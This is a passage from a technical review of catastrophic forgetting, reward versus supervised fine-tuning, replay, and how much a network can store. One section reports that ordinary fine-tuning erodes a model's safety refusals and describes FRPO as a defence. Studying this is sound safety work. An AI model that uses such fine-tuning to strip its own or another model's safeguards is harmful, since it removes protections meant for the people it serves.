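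The two methods change the preference between yes and no in the same direction. On any one prompt, the step from reward training equals the supervised step multiplied by the probability that the model already answers correctly. If that probability is 0.6, the step is 60% as long. The methods differ in what they do to the phrasing. A model that starts with no preference among phrasings never develops one under reward training, but under supervised fine-tuning it drifts towards the teacher's. For a phrasing that the teacher uses with probability ρ, out of M ways to give the same answer, the average first step along the mean μ of the new task's prompts is

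(η/2)(ρ − 1/M) μ

With two phrasings per answer and a teacher who uses one of them 90% of the time, this is 0.2ημ.

The drift matters because the model outputs only the highest-scoring phrasing. For example, on an old prompt where the correct answer is no, both ways of saying no might score 0.5 higher than both ways of saying yes. The new teacher scores the first way of saying yes much higher than the second, but scores the two ways of saying no equally. Training on the new teacher raises the first yes by 0.8 on the old prompt and lowers the second by 0.8. The average score for yes stays the same, but the first yes now scores 0.3 higher than both ways of saying no, so the model gives the wrong answer.

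Liang and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning causes some errors of this kind on both the old and the new task, for at least a limited period of training, while reward training causes none. The proof assumes that the model starts with perfect accuracy and no preference among phrasings, that the teacher's preference is stronger for one answer than for the other, and that reward training uses exact averages. Real language models start with many preferences and learn from small samples of answers. The result therefore shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much of a large model's forgetting it explains.

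### Disputes over the cause

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that reward training causes less forgetting, but they attribute this to a different cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input on seven question-answering tasks in turn. After supervised fine-tuning on all seven, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, had fallen from 52.1% to 40.1%. Reward training instead raised MMMU accuracy from 52.1% to 54.2%. Part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high in the supervised runs. Shenfeld and colleagues' curves avoid this weakness because they cover a range of learning rates for both methods.

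Lai and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty explains the difference and concluded that it is not the main reason. Shenfeld and colleagues' results agree, since reward training retained old skills without any penalty. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lai and colleagues instead attribute the difference to which prompts the model learns from. Reward training updates the model mainly on prompts where it can already produce meaningful answers, while supervised fine-tuning also forces it to reproduce answers to prompts beyond its ability.

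Shenfeld and colleagues describe this rival explanation as learning from wrong answers, and their comparison of four methods counts against that version. The comparison doesn't rule out prompt selection as the cause, because 1–0 Reinforce, which forgot little, also learns nothing from a prompt that the model never answers correctly. A supervised run on outside answers, restricted to prompts the model can sometimes solve, would help separate the two explanations.

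Another suggestion was that reward training changes only a small fraction of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the low-precision number format common in training, which rounds away very small changes to a weight. With a more precise format, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, question whether reward training protects old skills as well as these studies suggest. They point out that the datasets in Lai and colleagues' experiments were two to seven years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pre-training. They chose five more recent and less familiar tasks, including medical images, navigation and financial charts, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them in sequence. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks,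 measured right after training on each one and again at the end:

| Training | Right after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, another reward method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Ordinary reward training (GRPO) clearly caused the model to forget, though less than supervised fine-tuning did. It also weakened the model's broader abilities. On a set of other image-and-text benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning.

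Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks, because that is where the harm occurs. They prove that the drop in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H·D/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of 100 tokens and a D of 0.0002, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With answers of 1,000 tokens and a D of 0.01, the limit exceeds 1 and says nothing. The formula identifies a quantity that is safe to keep small, but it is too loose to predict how much a model will forget.

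Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty, which applies only to prompts from the current task, does not reliably improve retention. It reduced the average loss from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the table, but they found no consistent gain across three model sizes. They also say that Shenfeld and colleagues credit such a penalty for retention, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one in their experiments.

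The two positions are compatible if the divergence on new prompts rises and falls with the divergence on old prompts, because the divergence on new prompts can then predict forgetting. This is plausible when a model learns one new task in a few hundred or thousand steps, but less plausible over a sequence of five very different tasks. CPO tries to control the divergence on old tasks without keeping their data. It marks the weights that changed most during each earlier task and penalises further changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights accounts for most of the benefit.

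### Changes inside the network

Supervised fine-tuning also changes how a model represents text unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning by checking which random Wikipedia paragraphs they represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means no change, a reward-trained model scored 0.94 and a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

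Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the changes in individual attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. They wanted to find which of the 576 heads in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model form its chemistry circuit, the subset that produces its answers to chemistry questions.

They paired each question with an altered version, for example one with a different molecule or a rearranged answer key. They gave every head a mask value m between 0 and 1 and replaced its activity with

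(1 − m) × activity on the original question + m × activity on the altered question

They then adjusted the masks so that the model gave the altered question's answer while reading the original question. A penalty on the sum of the masks kept the number of swapped heads low. A head whose mask ends near 1 carries information that the answer depends on, so it belongs to the circuit. The researchers repeated the search after fine-tuning and called a head vulnerable if its mask was lower in the supervised model than in the reward-trained one by more than a set margin. This definition leaves out any heads that reward training weakened more.

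The original circuit had 297 heads. The supervised model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones, compared with 46% for a random selection of the same size. The reward-trained model's circuit had about 296 and included 68%, compared with 51% for a random selection. The supervised model's overlap is only slightly above chance, which could mean that training rebuilt the circuit or that the search finds a somewhat different circuit each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show which. The circuits also come from chemistry, the new task, so they provide only indirect evidence about the old skills that the model lost.

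The reward-trained model kept more of its old skills even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that divergence alone does not reliably predict forgetting. But they measured it on the old tasks, so the finding does not directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' claim about divergence on the new task. It is also compatible with Luo and colleagues' formula, which gives only the maximum forgetting possible at a given divergence. A model that rephrases its answers can have a large divergence and still be right. The reward-trained model also started from the supervised one, so the experiment shows what reward training does after supervised fine-tuning rather than in place of it.

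### Robots that learn in sequence

Hu and colleagues found that, under some conditions, a robot policy can learn a sequence of tasks with almost no forgetting, even without any method for protecting old skills. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a pre-trained model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of simulated manipulation tasks. They trained it on each task in turn with reinforcement learning, without access to earlier tasks.

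On the set that tests spatial relations, average success rose from 56.9% to 81.2%, compared with 85.8% for a robot trained on all the tasks together. Success on a task fell by an average of 0.3 points after the robot moved on to others. On tasks outside the training sequence, success rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. Methods designed to prevent forgetting offered no advantage. Elastic weight consolidation reached 66.1% because it restricted new learning, and replaying expert demonstrations reached 80.2%. Forgetting also stayed low with other robot models, in other task orders and over a sequence of 30 tasks.

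Three conditions made this possible: a large pre-trained model, on-policy reinforcement learning, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, B and A of rank 32 contain about 262,000 weights between them, against 16.8 million in W₀. Hu and colleagues removed each condition in turn and repeated the training on the spatial tasks:

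| Version | Final success | Forgetting (points) | Success on tasks outside the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning in place of reward | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Network of 12 million parameters | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |

The forgetting figure of 11.4 for the small network is misleadingly low because it counts only the ability lost on each task after training on that task. The network's average success fell from about 67% to 13%, so it must have lost much of its ability on tasks before it was trained on them.

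These results help explain why the NetHack agents of Wołczyk and colleagues collapsed under plain fine-tuning. Those agents also learned by on-policy reinforcement learning, but they had far smaller networks and no LoRA. LoRA is not always necessary to prevent forgetting, since Lai and colleagues trained every weight of a model similar in size to OpenVLA-OFT, and it kept its old skills under reward training.

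To see why size mattered, Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the new task's gradient g falls on weights that the pre-training tasks depend on:

Σ fᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ²

Here fᵢ is the importance of weight i to the old tasks, measured as in elastic weight consolidation and scaled so that the largest value is 1. The result was 0.02 in the large model and 0.16 in the small one, which is consistent with gradients overlapping less in a space with more dimensions. But the scaling makes the comparison uncertain, because one extremely important weight in the large model would lower the result for the whole network.

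LoRA's protection against forgetting does not seem to come from its low rank. Adapters of rank 512 changed the weight matrices in about as many independent directions as full fine-tuning (an average of 303 per layer, against 325), but they caused only 0.6 points of forgetting, compared with 40.9 for full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues emphasise that full fine-tuning changed some layers far more than others. Its changes were also about ten times as large overall, which may be enough to explain the difference in forgetting.

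### Refusals that disappear

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests may start complying with them after further training on harmless material. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In their experiments, training Llama 2 on ordinary instructions was enough to weaken its refusals.

This forgetting resembles that of the game agent that no longer visits the skull room. A set of arithmetic problems contains no harmful requests or refusals, so training on it does not correct the model if it becomes less likely to refuse. The developer may not notice the change because the model's score on the new task keeps improving.

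Most remedies apply during the later training, for example by mixing in old examples. They fail if whoever fine-tunes the model doesn't use them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the original safety training so that its effects last longer. Their method, FRPO, looks for a policy whose reward stays high even after the worst possible change within a certain KL divergence. This is equivalent to replacing the average reward with

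−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward for an answer and a smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers. Compare a policy that earns 0.8 every time with one that earns 1 in four cases out of five and 0 in the fifth. Both average 0.8. With λ = 0.2, the consistent policy scores 0.8 on the new measure and the other only 0.32. The inconsistent policy is fragile because it already gives bad answers sometimes, and a small shift in its probabilities can make them common.

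The best λ depends on how far later training is likely to move the policy. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate it as the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is the expected divergence. Across their fine-tuning runs, ρ was mostly between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. With a standard deviation of 0.07, that range gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and they used 0.2.

Researchers gave two 7-billion-parameter models safety training with either FRPO or standard GRPO, then fine-tuned both versions on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO versions refused harmful requests more often than the GRPO versions, though their refusals also weakened. This was not because they learned less from the later training. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the Mistral model's accuracy on school problems was 56.2% with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO.

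FRPO also helps preserve skills unrelated to safety. A model trained on mathematics with GRPO dropped from 73.0% to 42.3% on a mathematics test after learning from programming examples. With FRPO it dropped only to 64.5%, and both versions were equally good at programming afterward. FRPO assumes that later training stays within the chosen divergence limit, so it offers less assurance if someone exceeds that limit, carelessly or on purpose.

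### Replay in open models

Replay needs old training data, which the developers of many models do not release. Someone fine-tuning such a model can instead use answers that the model wrote before fine-tuning began. Jupiter-N, released in 2026, uses both old training data and model-written answers. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how Locai Labs built it from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model with public training data, to add Welsh, knowledge of British customs and better use of a computer terminal.

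About 22% of the roughly 116,000 training examples are replay examples, included to preserve old skills. About 15,000 come from Nemotron's original instruction-following data, and about 10,000 more, including examples of extended reasoning, were generated by the unmodified Nemotron. The terminal sessions are so long that the replay examples make up only about a tenth of the text. The replay data reflect the policy at the start of training and don't change as the model learns, although Drayson calls them on-policy.

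Jupiter-N scored 52.7% on terminal tasks, up from Nemotron's 43.6%, and 94.0% on school mathematics, up from 93.6%. Its instruction-following stayed the same or improved. It also completed slightly fewer harmful tasks in a safety test (73.4% instead of 78.6% with reasoning switched off), so the new training did not weaken its refusals on that test, although they were already weak. LoRA and the low learning rate used in training may also have protected old skills, and the report gives no results for a full-size version trained without replay.

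Drayson's trials on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron show more clearly what replay contributed, although other settings also differed between them. Without replay, the instruction-following score fell from 88.7% to 86.1%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7%. When the training data included answers that the original model had written to chat and instruction prompts, the instruction-following score was 88.2%, but mathematics accuracy was still only 81.1%.

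## How much a network of a given size can store

Replay can preserve an old skill only if the network has room for it alongside the new ones. Researchers have measured this capacity most precisely for facts, in bits per parameter. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Identifying one city out of 200 equally likely ones takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits.

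### Invented biographies

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage because nobody knows exactly how much information it contains, and a model can guess some of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore tested models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, then described the person in English sentences with varied wording. Since none of these attributes predicts another, a model has to memorise them. Together they contain 47.6 bits of information per person, excluding the name.

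After training, the researchers converted the model's remaining uncertainty into bits. If the model gives the correct value a probability p, then

stored bits = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(1/p)

A model that gives the correct birth city a probability of 1/4 is 2 bits short, so it has stored 5.6 of the 7.6 bits. The researchers added up the stored bits for all people, including a similar term for their names, and divided the total by the number of parameters. They ignored the model's errors on filler such as "was born in".

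Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. They learned nearly all the facts if the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. After only 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A network can therefore lack a fact because the fact appeared too rarely in training, even if a network of that size has room for it.

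Compressing a network after training can also reduce how much knowledge it stores. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. A policy compressed to fit on a robot's computer could lose responses this way without further training.

### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. They gave each model larger and larger data sets until the total it stored stopped growing. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 sequences.

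Across models, the storage limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

Two differences probably explain why this figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's. A model trained on the biographies also has to learn English and connect each fact with many phrasings, which the count of stored bits leaves out, whereas every memorised token of a random string is counted. The random-string models were also trained for much longer, with a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model trained on a set of 100,000 sequences saw each one about 20,000 times. Neither study measures how much each difference contributes. The lower figure is the safer guide for a policy, because a policy has to recognise the same situation in many forms.

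### The smallest network that remembers everything

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, fixed the set of facts and searched for the smallest network that could recall all of them. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to a random object, in the same form as "Paris, capital of, France". Training showed each fact up to 40,000 times, and an automated search chose the learning rate and other settings. For a transformer with one layer, the smallest width d that could hold N facts was about

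d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

This gives a width of 8.5 for 780 facts and 19.7 for 49,920 facts, so storing 64 times as many facts takes a network only about 2.3 times as wide.

This slow growth in width is consistent with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because width alone does not determine the number of parameters. The network also has a table with a separate vector for every subject, object and relation, and this table grows with the data. At 49,920 facts, it contains 99% of the parameters. When all parameters are counted, the networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest data sets. Basareh and colleagues suggest that language models may hold much more knowledge than earlier estimates imply, but their figure for all parameters agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's. It is lower than Morris and colleagues' figure, perhaps because Basareh and colleagues required perfect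 recall, whereas Morris and colleagues also counted partly memorised sequences.

A LoRA adapter may store much less information. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) trained adapters for a 2-billion-parameter model on 10,000 facts and found that they stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained weight. But the smaller adapters stored more per weight than the larger ones, which suggests that the larger ones were not full.

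### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If each fact takes up a fixed amount of space, the number of facts a model stores should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

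The method gives only rough estimates for models of undisclosed size. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it gives 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Refusals can distort the result, because a missing answer does not prove that a model never stored the fact. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, and Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals in the later versions. Larger models also tend to train on more text, so part of the relationship between size and factual recall may reflect how often each fact appeared in the training data.

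### A policy that is too small for its training data

Suppose a policy has 100 million parameters and stores 2 bits in each, or 200 million bits in total. Its training covers 10 million situations, and the correct response to each takes 40 bits to store, such as a sequence of 20 moves with four options per move. If no response can be predicted from the others, storing them all takes 400 million bits, so the policy can store at most half of them. At 1 bit per parameter it could store at most a quarter, and at 3.6 bits, nine tenths.

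Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, analysed how a network should use limited room to make its average loss as small as possible. If a situation makes up a fraction p of the training data, each bit stored about its response lowers the average loss by p. When all situations are equally common, the lowest possible loss is

p × (H − M)

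where H is the number of bits required and M the number available. (This leaves out any loss that no amount of storage could remove.) In the example, p is one in 10 million and 200 million bits are missing, so the average loss is 20 bits. It makes no difference which half of the responses the policy stores, or whether it stores half of the information about each one.

With unequal frequencies, the choice matters a great deal. Suppose 1 million of the situations are common and the other 9 million are rare:

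| | Common situations | Rare situations |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 million | 9 million |
| Share of training data | 90% | 10% |
| Fall in average loss per stored bit | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Responses stored at the lowest loss | 1 million | 4 million |

A bit used for a common situation lowers the loss 81 times as much as a bit used for a rare one. The loss is therefore lowest when the network stores all the common responses, which take 40 million bits, and uses the remaining 160 million bits for 4 million of the rare ones. The average loss is then only 2.2 bits, because the 5 million missing responses belong to situations that make up 5.6% of the data.

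A test that draws situations in the same proportions as training would score this policy at 94% or higher, even though it lacks half the responses. More training on the same mixture would not help, because storing another rare response would mean losing something at least as valuable.

Training does not find the best allocation exactly, but language models learn facts in roughly this order. Pan, Wang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on invented biographies, some of which appeared far more often than others (*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, 2025). Small models learned only the most frequent facts, and larger ones added rarer ones. The models gave made-up answers about facts below a certain frequency, which depended on the model's size, even when those facts had appeared many times in training.

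### Competition from other training data

A fact also competes with everything else in the training data. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text, where extra room always helps a little because there is more to learn about language and the world. In their analysis, a network should store a fact only if this lowers the average loss more than using the same room for web text. The benefit of extra room for web text shrinks as the model grows, so the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing also falls:

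minimum frequency ∝ 1/M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls with capacity. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are roughly 14 times as rare.

The change at the threshold can be abrupt. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details in 1.28 million biographies when the biographies made up 30% of its training data, but about 80% of them when the biographies made up 40%. Longer training helped little below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mixture with 20% biographies, still had near-zero accuracy after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had needed only 1,000 exposures when they trained on biographies alone.

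Gu and colleagues found that discarding some of the biographies could raise accuracy. When they trained the larger model on a random 56% of the biographies, without raising the share of biographies in the mixture, each remaining biography appeared more often and accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. With 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy stayed near zero. A policy that faces too many rare situations may therefore learn more if its training concentrates on some of them.

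A network may lack a rare fact even when it has room to store it. Huang and colleagues found that updates for common material can undo what a small model has just learned about a rare task. This interference would also produce a threshold that depends on how often the material appears and how large the model is. Gu and colleagues' theory assumes an ideal learner and leaves out such interference.

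### What a policy does without a stored response

A network still produces an output when it has not stored the right response. During training, it can reduce its loss in such situations by learning the single answer that would do best on average if it had no access to the input.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) showed that when an input differs greatly from the training data, a network's output is often close to the best constant answer, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input. For an ordinary image classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in training. As the researchers rotated images or added noise, the classifiers' outputs moved towards those frequencies. The same trend appeared across eight data sets, including one of text, but not for images altered specifically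 to fool a network.

Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights poorly, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, which are constants the network adds whatever the input. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced roughly the best single answer to give for every input.

How a network responds to an unfamiliar image depends on what it learns to predict. Suppose the reward is 1 for choosing the right one of ten labels, −4 for choosing a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. A random guess then earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts the reward of each option tends to decline when an image is unfamiliar. A standard classifier never declines, because its training data contain no examples of declining.

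These inputs were new to the network, but a policy can also lack the response to a situation it was trained on. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to that case. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a set of questions, some of which it could not answer from its earlier training. A model has difficulty learning the right answers to such questions, but it easily learns what their answers usually look like.

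In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while unfamiliar questions were all labelled B or C. The less familiar a new question was, the more often the model chose B or C. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mainly when it lacked the answer. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model used the phrase equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

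Rewards had a similar effect. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, guessing among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model learned to guess when declining also lost 3 points, and to decline when declining scored 0.

A game agent could die if it has to guess because it has not stored the right response. If walking on is correct in 80% of the situations whose responses it has not stored, its best blind guess in any of them is to walk on with probability 0.8, even when a skull is approaching. The agent would then behave as if the room were unfamiliar, although it had trained there and forgotten nothing.

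### When a network cannot tell what it knows

A policy can decline or act cautiously only if it recognises that it lacks the response, and this recognition takes up memory too. Guo and Li studied a network that has to judge whether statements are true, when the true ones are random and vastly outnumbered by plausible false ones. They proved that if memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual training loss gives every true statement the same high confidence. It also gives that confidence to a fraction q of the false statements and rejects the rest. The memory required for each true statement is

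log₂(1/q) bits

With 2 bits per true statement, the network confidently accepts a quarter of the false ones. With 10 bits, it accepts about one in a thousand. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because the accepted false statements have exactly the same score as the true ones.

Small transformers trained to recognise about 15,000 random strings of letters produced scores that were more spread out than in the theory, but they gave some strings they had never seen the same high scores as memorised ones. The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model behaved similarly.

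This limits the "I don't know" method. It may work when a broad clue, such as an obscure subject, shows that the model is unlikely to know the answer, but it should work less well when known and unknown cases look equally plausible. The result also suggests that a policy may respond to a new situation as confidently as if it had trained on it.

### Why skills can take less room than facts

The storage limits above apply to unrelated responses. A skill usually follows a rule, and a rule can take far fewer bits than a table of its results. For example, there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each pair has one of 1,999 possible sums. Storing the sums as if they were unrelated would take about 11 million bits, or 5.5 million parameters at 2 bits each. Column addition needs only a table for adding two digits and a carry. That table has 200 entries with 20 possible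 results, so it takes less than 900 bits, plus whatever the network needs to apply it to each column.

The number of situations a policy is trained on is a poor guide to how large its network needs to be. If the same movement avoids every rolling skull, for example, the policy does not need a separate response for each room. Knowing that a network stores 2 bits per parameter is not enough to tell how many skills it can hold, because the capacity each skill uses depends on which rule the network finds.

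Networks do not always find the shorter rule. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts that came in pairs, where "a is a sibling of b" implies "b is a sibling of a". A smaller transformer could hold these facts than was needed for the same number of random ones, but only when the researchers tuned many training settings. When they tuned just the learning rate and batch size, both kinds of facts required the same width.

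Limited capacity may even help a network learn general rules. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, performance on new text began to improve once the data exceeded the model's storage capacity, possibly because a model that can no longer memorise every example has to use what the examples share.

Rare skills can still be lost. Gu and colleagues mixed web text with exercises in calculating the slope of a line between two points. The same short method solved all 99 million possible questions, but models again got almost none right until model size or the share of exercises in the mixture passed a threshold. Learning a general rule can save a lot of capacity, but only if the network sees enough examples to learn it.

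By one estimate, the model size needed for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. Li later found no clear improvement in knowledge of obscure facts at a given size among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026. Better training methods can thus fit more skill into the same network, but they have not noticeably increased the number of unrelated facts it holds.

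Many skills combine a rule with exceptions, and each exception takes extra capacity to store. Suppose an agent has learned to jump whenever a skull comes close, but in one room it has to wait because a jump would hit the ceiling. Storing the rule takes few bits for each room where it is useful, while the exception is useful in only one room. If capacity is short, training on the average loss will tend to drop the exception first. The agent will then jump in that room with full confidence, because it falls back on the general rule instead of guessing.

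## How training can reduce a network's ability to learn

A policy can also lack a response even though its network has room to store it. Suppose an agent first reaches the skull room after fifty million frames of training. It jumps the skull a few times by luck and the rewards enter its training data, but it never learns to jump reliably. A new network of the same size would learn the jump from the same data. Training has reduced the agent's ability to learn, an effect called capacity loss. No checkpoint of this agent can jump the skull reliably, whereas an earlier checkpoint could if the agent had learned the jump and then forgotten it.

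### Measuring the ability to learn

Lyle and colleagues measure this ability by the error that remains after training on new targets:

C = average of (g(x) − f(x))²

Here f is a randomly chosen target function, x is an input, and g is the network after a fixed amount of training on f. They call C the target-fitting capacity, although a larger C means that the network learns less well. They tested Atari agents in four steps:

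1. Save a checkpoint and its replay buffer every million frames.
2. Create a second network with random weights. Its outputs on game screens are the new targets.
3. Train the checkpoint to reproduce these outputs for a fixed number of updates (50,000 according to the main text, 10,000 according to the appendix).
4. Record the remaining error, then repeat with other random targets.

If the error in fitting the targets rises from one checkpoint to the next, the agent is losing its ability to learn. The targets have to be unrelated to the game because, when an agent never scores, a network that always outputs zero predicts the agent's future reward almost perfectly. A test based on the game's own targets would rate that network highly.

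Lyle and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on five games over 50 million frames. In most games, later checkpoints were modestly worse at fitting random targets. The effect was clearer in a smaller experiment, where networks learned 30 random functions in turn on the same 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks made larger errors with each new function, while networks with about a million weights got better. On harder functions, some of the larger networks also got worse.

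### Collapsed features

The outputs of a network's last hidden layer are its features, and the final layer combines them into action values. If the skull room and an empty room produce identical features, no change to the final layer can give the two rooms different values.

Lyle and colleagues therefore also measured the feature rank, which approximates the number of independent directions in which the features vary. They put the features of n situations into the rows of a matrix, divided it by √n, and counted the singular values above 0.01. Each singular value measures the size of the features along one direction. For example, suppose there are four situations and two features. If two situations give (1, 0) and the others give (0, 1), both singular values are 0.71 and the rank is 2. If all four give (1, 1), the rank is 1. If all the features shrink almost to zero, the rank is 0.

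Feature rank was higher in *Pong*, where points come often, than in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they are rare. It fell furthest in QR-DQN, an agent that predicts a whole distribution of future rewards and so has many outputs per action. When an agent never finds a reward, the correct value of every action is zero, and the network can produce zeros by shrinking its features. Lyle and colleagues prove this for an idealised network with infinitely many outputs, whose features after training time t are

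Φ(t) = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ(0)

Here P contains the probabilities of moving between situations, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount on future rewards. Because γ is below 1, every feature decays to zero. Real networks differ from this ideal, but their units can also get stuck at zero once the features are small.

In games where Rainbow stayed below human level, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half the human average. This correlation does not show that collapsed features caused the low scores, because an agent that finds more rewards also has more situations to tell apart.

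Better evidence comes from a remedy called Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), which adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to equal 100 times their values from before training. The network can do this only if its features keep some of their original variety. InFeR improved Rainbow's average performance across 57 Atari games, with a large gain in *Montezuma's Revenge*. A simpler agent that explored only by occasional random actions scored nothing in that game without InFeR. With InFeR, it overtook the ordinary Rainbow agent in the last 40 million frames.

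InFeR slowed learning in some games, including *Asteroids*. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, removed or reversed this disadvantage, which suggests that InFeR's penalty had used up capacity the network needed.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Memento agent started with all the weights of an original agent that had stopped improving, and it scored higher than the original had. A network with those weights could therefore still learn, so capacity loss does not explain every plateau in the game.

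### Inactive units

Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit outputs zero in every situation, the slope of the loss is zero for both its incoming and its outgoing weights, so training no longer changes them. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by

average activity of the unit / average activity of all units in its layer

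and call it dormant if the score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a unit with an average activity of 0.05 is dormant in a layer that averages 1.

The share of dormant units rose steadily in Atari agents, and units that became dormant usually stayed dormant. To find the cause, the researchers trained image classifiers with fixed labels and with labels that they reshuffled periodically. The number of dormant units fell with fixed labels but jumped at each reshuffle. Dormant units also became more common in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, unless the targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore matter more than changing situations. An agent's targets change constantly because it computes them from its own value estimates.

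Sokar and colleagues then trained an agent with many dormant units to imitate a better one. Its performance got worse, while a new network trained the same way kept improving. The old network could also have differed from the new one in other ways, such as having larger weights, so a more direct test is to revive the dormant units. Their method, ReDo, periodically gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. Across 17 Atari games, the performance of ordinary agents collapsed when the researchers increased the number of updates per step to as much as eight times the default. Agents trained with ReDo benefited from the extra updates.

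### Growing weights

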